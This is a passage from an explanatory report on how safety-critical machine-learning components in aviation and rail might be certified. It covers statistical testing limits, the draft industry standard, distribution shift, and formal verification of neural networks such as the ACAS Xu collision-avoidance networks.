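The first unfamiliar runway, at Vero Beach, was harder. The system performed well on two of the four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty was high, so it correctly gave no guidance. On the second flight, it performed well on all the approaches to another unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach, despite glare from the sun. On the first of these, it placed the aircraft slightly too low and too close because the runway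 width in the database was slightly wrong, which more training would not fix.

During cruise between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. In sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the computer could search the whole picture only once every 1.4 seconds. In the evening, the FAA pilots could see a runway that the system missed, though the final landing was in light well below the system's stated limits. The team had switched off the check for unfamiliar pictures because it wasn't finished, so the flights provide no evidence about that check.

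Eighteen approaches are enough to show that the design can work, but far too few to support a claim about its failure rate. The study was not a full certification exercise. According to a press release on AVweb (2022), the FAA released it in May 2022 to help inform its certification policy. EASA included the landing system among the worked examples in its 2024 guidance.

### The draft standard

In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the industry's process standard by the end of 2022, but it is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, gives a target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to address. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from June 2026, puts publication at the end of the year. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft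 with a target of 31 December 2026. Given these delays, another would not be surprising.

The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and the ground systems used in air traffic management. It includes only supervised learning and models that stay frozen in service. The highest assurance level it allows is C, or the corresponding levels for ground systems. A second issue will add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

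The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors and information security. An applicant with a landing aid could therefore meet the whole standard without showing that a pilot would notice wrong guidance or have the operational explanation needed to judge it. The security gap matters during development as well as in flight, because someone who tampers with the training data can change the component's behaviour without touching its software. EUROCAE plans separate reports on both subjects by the end of 2026. The supporting material and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so early applicants may have to work without them.

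### Judging data, generalisation and robustness

The steps require complete and representative data, and a robust model that generalises. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find out how an applicant could demonstrate these properties. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, damage detection in photographs of aircraft, and a collision-avoidance system for drones.

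In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative a dataset is. The methods they tested could not isolate even a few of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation. Results were encouraging for images and tables of numbers, but not for speech. The researchers recommend using the operating domain to specify the data before training, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what data is missing.

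For generalisation, they tested mathematical bounds. Let M be the error measured on the data and N the average error over the whole operating domain. A bound has the form

P(N − M < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the allowed gap and δ is a small probability of having drawn an unlucky set of data. If M is 3%, ε is 2% and δ is one in a thousand, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the error on new inputs is below 5%. MLEAP obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an extreme case, an image classifier with 65% accuracy on held-out pictures, for which the theory guaranteed only a little over 5%. Some measures in common use even point the wrong way and give better scores to models that generalise worse.

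All such bounds assume that the data resemble what the component will meet in service. Nobody can yet measure that resemblance well, so a precise bound may inspire more confidence than it should. Belkacem and colleagues also warn that an accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of defects are missed. A damage detector that finds 95% of defects might miss a few of every kind or nearly all lightning-strike damage.

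Most robustness properties that engineers can verify are local. Engineers can show that small changes to one picture will not change the answer, but that result does not apply to other pictures. Wider guarantees are possible only in some systems with few inputs. Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests, formal proofs and expert review, because each covers something the others do not.

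In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) take the assessor's perspective and list the evidence they consider necessary for a frozen network trained by supervised learning. It covers the requirements, the model design and choice of algorithm, the performance achieved, the conversion into executable form, the integration into the aircraft system, and the verification of all of these. Developers have to provide evidence of performance during development, after training, and after conversion, which would reveal whether the converted model behaves differently. But the researchers do not say how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, so a developer could produce every item on the list without knowing whether an authority should accept the evidence.

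### Whether a good process shows that the product is good

A team can follow every step of the W carefully and still produce a bad network. The same objection applies to conventional software development, but software built that way has a service record. Nobody has shown that teams who follow the W produce safer networks than teams who don't.

SAE International and EUROCAE reply that the standard doesn't rely on process alone. Developers must also analyse the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if that analysis calls for a level above C. The standard also excludes models that keep learning in service. The more serious the consequences, the more objectives developers must meet. Under what the committee calls a performance-based approach, the model must also reach stated thresholds, with an agreed level of error.

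The last of these is the best answer, because measured performance is evidence about the product. But that evidence is only as good as the test data, and MLEAP found no reliable way to judge whether the data are good enough. The cap at level C sensibly limits the damage a bad network can do, but it gives no reason to think the network is good. The committee also argues that a deployed model is simply software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with an agreed level of error, since a network that meets its threshold will still get some inputs wrong.

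The Daedalean project supports both sides. Its process exposed the weakness on unfamiliar runways, as a good process should. But it did so only because the team held out entire runways, and a less careful team could have produced the same documents while holding out randomly chosen frames. An assessor therefore has to check how the developer divided the data, as well as confirm that the records exist. In research for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, instead argue directly from properties of the finished product.

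## How much testing a learned component would need

Testing the finished component avoids the question of whether a good process makes a good product. How long the tests must run depends on how serious a failure would be. A few months may be enough if the consequences would be minor, but hundreds of thousands of years are needed if they would be catastrophic.

### Testing without a failure

A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, but it still has a probability of failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software is either right or wrong about each input, but nobody can predict which inputs will arrive or when, so the failures come at random times.

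If a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

Testers want to run the component long enough that a bad one would probably have failed. For 95% confidence, they accept a 5% chance of passing a component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, λ. The chance that such a component runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3, so the test must last about 3/λ hours.

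| Target rate | Aviation consequence | Failure-free testing | Time with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | Minor | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | Major | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | Hazardous | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | Catastrophic | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

Testers can divide the hours among many units. A hundred units could complete the hours in the 10⁻⁵ row in four months, but even 10,000 units would need 34 years for the 10⁻⁹ row. EASA's initial cap at assurance level C is therefore close to the point where direct testing stops being practical. This may be a coincidence, since regulators do not apply the numerical targets to software.

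The test is harder to pass than the table suggests, because a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would fail it 19 times out of 20. A component needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than its target to have a 90% chance of passing. One failure during the test raises the required time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ hours if the component is left unchanged. If the developers retrain it, they must restart the test because the retrained version is a new component.

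The same reasoning works for a protection function that acts only on demand. If it may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 demands (3/0.0001) without a failure. At one simulated demand a minute, that takes three weeks. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times would show almost nothing, so the demands must be realistic and varied, which is the difficult part.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

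Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is slightly stricter than the target in the last row of the table. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Developers normally fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether they could extrapolate from the improvement after each fix. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding just the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a network, because retraining can change all the weights, and a network that gets better at foggy pictures may get worse at others.

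The argument has an exception for systems that receive infrequent inputs and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 1.3 years for one that receives an input a day. A network that suggests cruising altitudes is closer to the low end of these input rates and has a much looser reliability target. But testers also have to work out the right answer for every case, which often takes longer than running the program.

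Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that even the combined evidence from testing, good engineering practice and redundancy would often fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Other writers often cite them for a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. They also note that targets had become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B to 10⁻⁹ for the proposed UK EPR reactor.

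According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### From a test set to the operating domain

The 3/λ rule is of little use for individual pictures, because a network that reads pictures will get some of them wrong. Its developers need to get from the error rate on a test set to the error rate in service. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, provides a way. Let M again be the measured error rate and N the true rate over the operating domain. For n independent test cases,

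P(N − M ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of an unlucky test set, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

Suppose a developer wants the true error rate to be less than 0.01 above the measured one, with δ at one in a million. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, n is 13.8/(2 × 0.0001), or about 69,000 test cases. Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes about 6.9 million. Changing δ has much less effect, as relaxing it to one in a thousand only halves these numbers.

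Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million test pictures for their runway network would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. At that rate, 6.9 million pictures would take about 320 flying hours and most of a year of labelling, which is a lot of work but possible.

The inequality works for any model because it uses only the test results. It requires that the developers fix the model before seeing the test data, and that the test cases are independent and occur in the same proportions as in service.

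Developers could avoid the cost of a test set if they could calculate a bound from the training data. But training selected this particular network because it did well on those data, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are H of them, the formula becomes

n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

A modest network might have a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. It then has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With 200,000 training pictures, ε is about 7.4. The developer could guarantee only that the true error rate is less than 740 percentage points above the measured one, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

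Researchers have improved on this by noting that engineers can often compress a trained network, or change its weights slightly, without much effect, in which case it behaves like a much simpler network. Balduzzi and colleagues still found such bounds significantly weaker than those from test data. They recommend using test data to support the performance claim and complexity measures to spot an overcomplicated network, which seems sensible.

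### Errors per picture and failures per hour

If every error were a dangerous failure, a network processing ten camera pictures a second could make only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per picture to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Comparing successive pictures relaxes that requirement, but how much depends on why the network makes mistakes.

Suppose a detector misses a person on the track in 1% of pictures, and the train has time to take ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If every miss has a cause that lasts through all ten pictures, such as low sun, the detector misses the person in all ten or in none, and the probability of missing all ten is 10⁻². Even if only one miss in a thousand had such a cause, that probability would be about 10⁻⁵. The detector is 99% accurate per picture in all three cases, so measuring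 its accuracy per picture can't show which case applies.

Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some occur at isolated points where changing a single pixel might correct the answer, so the next picture is no more likely than usual to be wrong. Others occur where the training data were sparse or the task is harder, and these tend to affect several pictures in a row. Developers should therefore measure the error separately in different parts of the operating domain.

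Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability that their system would lose a runway it was following, assuming that it missed the runway in 10% of pictures and, for simplicity, that the misses were independent. Over five minutes, the probability was 1.6% if the system stopped following the runway after five consecutive misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it stopped after ten. Errors in their other network, which measures the runway's outline, stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. If the misses are similarly correlated, ten in a row would be far more common than the calculation implies.

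This correlation also makes a test set less informative than the same number of independent pictures. If we count one independent case every three seconds, a million pictures contain only about 55,000 independent cases, fewer than the 69,000 needed for the looser Hoeffding calculation. Even 55,000 is too high for a claim about unfamiliar runways. All the pictures of one runway share its markings and surroundings, so the relevant number may be closer to the number of runways in the test.

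Counting encounters works better than counting pictures. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the target is 10⁻⁹ missed obstacles per hour. The detector may then miss one obstacle in 100,000, and to show this, testers need 300,000 encounters without a miss. That is a lot to stage, but much less than 3 billion hours of driving. Each encounter includes the whole run of pictures, so testers don't have to assume that errors in different pictures are independent. They do need a reliable figure for how often trains meet obstacles, and the staged obstacles must resemble real ones.

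### When service differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the inputs that arrive in service. Paul and colleagues give a clear example in their results for small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera pictures. The figures below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Training pictures | Tested in the afternoon | Tested in the morning | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
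|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A developer who tested the afternoon network only by day could collect millions of pictures and get a very precise result without discovering the problem at night. Training on all four conditions helped a lot, but the error at night was still four to six times as high as in the other conditions. The average error of the network trained this way is 6.4 if a quarter of the landings are at night and 15.7 if they all are, so an airline that switched to night freight would get much larger errors from the same network.

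Conditions can also change when someone replaces or recalibrates a sensor, which Paul and colleagues list as a possible cause of failure. Adjusting the pictures beforehand may not solve the problem. Cima and colleagues point out that a dark picture brightened by software to the usual level may contain less information than one taken in good light.

A random test set can also miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one case in 100,000, a random set of 69,000 cases has about an even chance of containing no example of it. Yet a component that always fails in a condition that occurs once in 100,000 hours has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the strictest target. Testers can collect extra examples of rare conditions and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. This works only for conditions that someone has thought of, such as the desert backgrounds and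 runways wider than 50 metres that Balduzzi and colleagues knew their data lacked.

### How far to believe a simulator

Simulation appears to make this much testing practical. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, would finish 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Testers can shorten this time further with importance sampling, which makes difficult cases more common in the simulator and then reduces their weight in the result. If fog is 1,000 times more common in the simulator than in service, each failure in fog counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites several recent methods of this kind for estimating the failure probability of systems whose workings testers cannot inspect.

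Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible. They think the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the method of judging each answer can be completely trusted. Suppose a component passes 3 billion simulated hours, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The expected failure rate is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a hundred times the target. Running more simulated hours would not lower it.

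This is a particular problem for camera systems, because the simulated pictures have to affect the network as real ones would. All the pictures in Paul and colleagues' example came from a flight simulator and showed one runway, so the night results may differ at a real airport. In one part of their analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated whole approaches without pictures, by adding random errors to the true position of the runway. They set the spread of these errors from their data. Extra approaches then take almost no effort to generate, but each error was drawn independently and from a bell-shaped distribution. Their measurements departed from that shape mostly among the extreme errors, which matter most for safety.

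The best check on a simulator is to run matching cases in it and in reality. *FalconWing* (2025) landed an ultra-light indoor drone ten times, then replayed each landing in a simulator from the same starting position. All ten simulated landings succeeded. Ten matched cases can reveal a simulator that is badly wrong, but they are too few to show whether it reproduces failures that occur once in a million landings. Ten successes only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 26%.

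### Claiming more from fewer tests

An assessor usually starts with some information, such as that the developers followed a strict process or that a similar product has worked well for years. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice is best treated as evidence that software has no faults at all, because it doesn't directly support any particular failure rate. They also complain that there is little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work, even for conventional software.

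Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine such beliefs with test results. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, called a prior, and updates them afterwards. An optimistic prior can make a short test look convincing, and few assessors could defend every detail of their prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

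Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a protection function has no faults and has no opinion about how often it would fail if it had any. In the worst case, a faulty version would fail just rarely enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests. After n demands without a failure, the expected probability of failure on the next one is then at most about 0.04/n, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for 30,000 demands. This isn't directly comparable with the 10⁻⁴ that testing alone supports, because that figure is a 95% confidence bound, not an expected probability. The result also depends heavily on the initial belief. If the assessor were only 50% sure, the limit on the expected probability would be about seven times higher.

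This version of the method is a poor fit for a camera network, because testers already know that the network makes mistakes. An assessor could apply it to a larger event, such as missing a person throughout a whole approach, but would need grounds for believing that this might never happen. A mathematical proof about part of the operating domain might provide such grounds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that evaluation on held-out data cannot be sufficient for an assurance case, and examines the internal workings of a landing network. Evidence about those workings could make an assessor more confident, but turning it into a percentage would still require judgement.

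An assessor who instead believes that a new version is at least as reliable as the old one could count some of the old test results as evidence for the new one. City Research Online, the repository of City, University of London, lists work from 2020 and 2021 on such claims, along with a study of operational testing for autonomous vehicles. The belief is harder to justify for a retrained network, which may have lost some of the old version's abilities.

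Service history can supply far more hours than a test programme. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 3 million hours in a year, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour if there were no failures. The same fleet would need a thousand failure-free years to support 10⁻⁹. The 7.1 × 10⁸ accident-free hours that Short counted for railway equipment support an accident rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, but only by pooling several products. Service hours count fully only if the component and its surroundings stay the same and somebody records every failure. Passengers also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, unless the component runs without anyone acting on its output. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement for some systems early in their lives, which would at least be more honest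 than claiming a figure that nobody has shown.

The last option is to lower the reliability required of the component. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that tests cannot demonstrate the reliability required in avionics and questions whether the software needs it. If something else stops 9,999 out of 10,000 component failures from becoming accidents, a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour allows the component 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The required testing then falls from 3 billion hours to 300,000. The other protection might be a second channel or an operator, but it has to work in the situations where the component fails. In fog that hides an obstacle from a camera, for example, a driver may not see it either.

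## Proving properties of a neural network

A test checks one input at a time, so even a very long test programme supports only a statistical claim. Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once. Engineers choose a region X and a condition P, and a computer program tries to prove that

for every input x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P

The program searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region. If it finds one, engineers can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. The program may also run out of time before doing either.

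Engineers might try to prove that the network that suggests cruising altitudes never suggests more than 37,000 feet for an aircraft heavier than 70 tonnes, under any wind and temperature in the operating domain.

### A worked example

The common type of node that turns negative sums into zero and keeps positive ones is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. This network has one input and two ReLUs:

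y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

Suppose an engineer needs to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method carries a range of values through each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The method therefore puts the difference, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The range from −0.5 to 1 is correct but too wide to prove the property. The method treats the two units as independent, although they share the same x. To reach y = 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and no more than 0.5 in the second. Splitting the problem into two cases removes this error:

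- If x is at most 0.5, the second unit is inactive and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is above 0.5, the second unit is active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

So y never exceeds 0.5, and the property holds. The first unit needs no split because x is never negative.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so ten units can give 1,024 cases and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

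Verification programs avoid most of the splits by using better bounds. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below the line x − 0.5 or above the line 0.5x. Putting the first line into the formula gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, and putting in the second gives y ≥ x − 0.5x, which is at least 0. These bounds are exact without any splitting. In a larger network, straight lines usually give bounds that are somewhat loose, and the program splits units only until the bounds are tight enough.

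### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the early work on verifying neural networks used the same example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA was developing. The designers calculated in advance how good each possible advisory would be in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The table's size, more than 2 gigabytes, was a concern for certified avionics.

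*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how neural networks can approximate such a table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks were trained to match the scores and to keep the advisories in the same order of preference.

The prototype that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks and selects one based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. All 45 networks fit in less than 3 megabytes.

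Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so it could still give a wrong advisory for an input between those tested. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex starts from a trial solution that may break the ReLU rule at some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

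| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
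| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The 35 failures of property 2 were harmless and came from a mistake in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. The failure of property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

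These run times are now out of date. Researchers still use the networks as a benchmark in an annual contest, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 version had 186 questions about the ten properties, and three programs answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 for every network in under three seconds, not counting start-up time. Property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle, is false, and the winning program found a counterexample in less than half a second.

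### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but whether a collision occurs depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves after each one. Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the aircraft's motion.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified, open-source systems in this way, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Both were inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

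Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 networks themselves. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. They divided these situations into small cells and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before reaching each cell. They kept only the earlier positions from which the networks would have commanded the turn that leads into the cell, then repeated the step. A near-collision is impossible if no earlier positions remain, but possible if the path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

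Researchers checking a neural-network collision-avoidance system rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks, to make the number of cases manageable. When the rounded system failed, they used finer rounding until they found collisions in the original system too. They had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, so a real encounter would be harder for the system to handle. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

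*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) considered vertical advisories in encounters of any length. One network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then unsafely reversed the advisory to a descent of at least the same rate.

The proofs in the 2017 table were sound evidence about individual advisories, but even the complete set would not have shown that the aircraft stay apart. An assessor who saw only the table could easily have thought, wrongly, that the networks were nearly ready to fly.

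### What verification programs can handle in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them using straight-line bounds and splitting on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The table shows the winner's results on some question sets.

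| Network | What may vary | Questions | Proved | False | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Five measurements | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Sensor readings over time | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Camera-guided taxiing, with generated pictures | Position, heading and two scene variables | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
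| Recognising objects, 200 classes | Every pixel, slightly | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Recognising objects, small transformers | Every pixel, slightly | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs, one-bit weights | Every pixel, slightly | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Collins Aerospace supplied neural networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and several verification programs answered all 62 questions about them. The questions were of two kinds, both of which a maintenance engineer can understand. Some were about whether the estimate stays within an expected range for given sensor readings, and others were about whether it moves in the right direction as a reading rises.

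A network's size no longer reliably indicates how hard its properties are to prove. The winning program proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Contributors had removed the easy questions from several image sets beforehand, so the programs may do better on a typical picture than they did in the table.

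Developers can also train networks in ways that make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the answer was correct and provably stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. These figures are far too low for a detector that protects people on a railway.

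### Why a camera is different

When the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, engineers can write the region and the condition as inequalities. Cofer (2023) reports a check of this kind on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

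For the obstacle detector on a train, the property would be that the network reports an obstacle whenever a picture shows a person on the track. The output condition is simple, but nobody can write down the input region, which is the set of all pixel patterns that show a person on the track. An exact definition of that set would itself be a perfect detector, so there would be no need to train one.

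Engineers therefore settle for local proofs, which cover small changes to one labelled picture. In the competition's transformer questions, every colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture may change by up to one step on a scale of 0 to 255. Even if we count only whole steps, each proof covers more than 10⁹⁰⁰ pictures, which all look the same to a human. If the picture shows a person, the proof doesn't cover that person wearing a different coat or standing one pace to the left.

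Regions based on physical movements are more meaningful, but the movements in the competition are minute. In the indoor set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel in a single scene would take about 50,000 such proofs. Larger movements are harder to verify because each pixel can take any value between its lowest and highest during the movement. The region then includes many pictures that no camera could take, and a program may raise a false alarm over one of them.

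A promising alternative is to put a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. The generator produces an image from a few numbers, which in the taxiing example are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables for changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then write the property in terms of position and heading, and the verification program analyzes the two networks as one.

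However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never produces snow on the taxiway, the proof doesn't apply to snowy taxiways. Engineers would have to show that the generator's pictures include everything the real camera might capture, which is the same problem as showing that data is representative. For now, proofs about camera networks are useful evidence of robustness to small disturbances, but they can't show that a detector finds people.

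### Rounding, conversion and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different outputs. This matters only when an output is very close to the limit. In the worked example, y never exceeds 0.5 and the limit is 0.6, so the margin is much larger than the rounding error.

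Rounding affects the verification programs too. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that its results could still be wrong. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the competition, the organisers run the network on every proposed counterexample. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, they don't penalise the program that proposed the counterexample, but they don't use it to overrule another program's proof either.

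Converting a network to run on the onboard computer changes it, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to the converted version. Developers should verify the converted version or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's.

Verification programs also have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is much harder to notice. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer from the winner, 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and 955 from Agate, an unfinished newcomer. These counts include missing counterexamples. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. ACT may be better at these questions, but the set is a poor test of that because its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate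 program can check, which would also help assessors.

A proof about a network assumes that its inputs are correct. If a sensor can misjudge the distance by 100 metres, engineers have to widen the input region by that much or prove the property again with the error included. They also have to verify the ordinary code that prepares the inputs and, in ACAS Xu, the code that chooses among the 45 networks.

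### How much credit regulators give

The industry standard DO-333 allows developers of conventional airborne software to replace some tests with proofs. Learned components have no equivalent provision yet. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a project with Collins Aerospace that examined how formal methods could help meet EASA's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model.

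Proofs have a limited role, and how much testing they can replace is not established. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* acknowledges that several areas still need research to find efficient and practicable ways to meet the objectives in the agency's concept papers. For now, an applicant can offer a proof as supporting evidence but has to persuade the authority of its value in each case. In rail and nuclear power, the known uses of learned components are outside the most critical safety functions, so assessors have had little need to decide how much weight to give such a proof.

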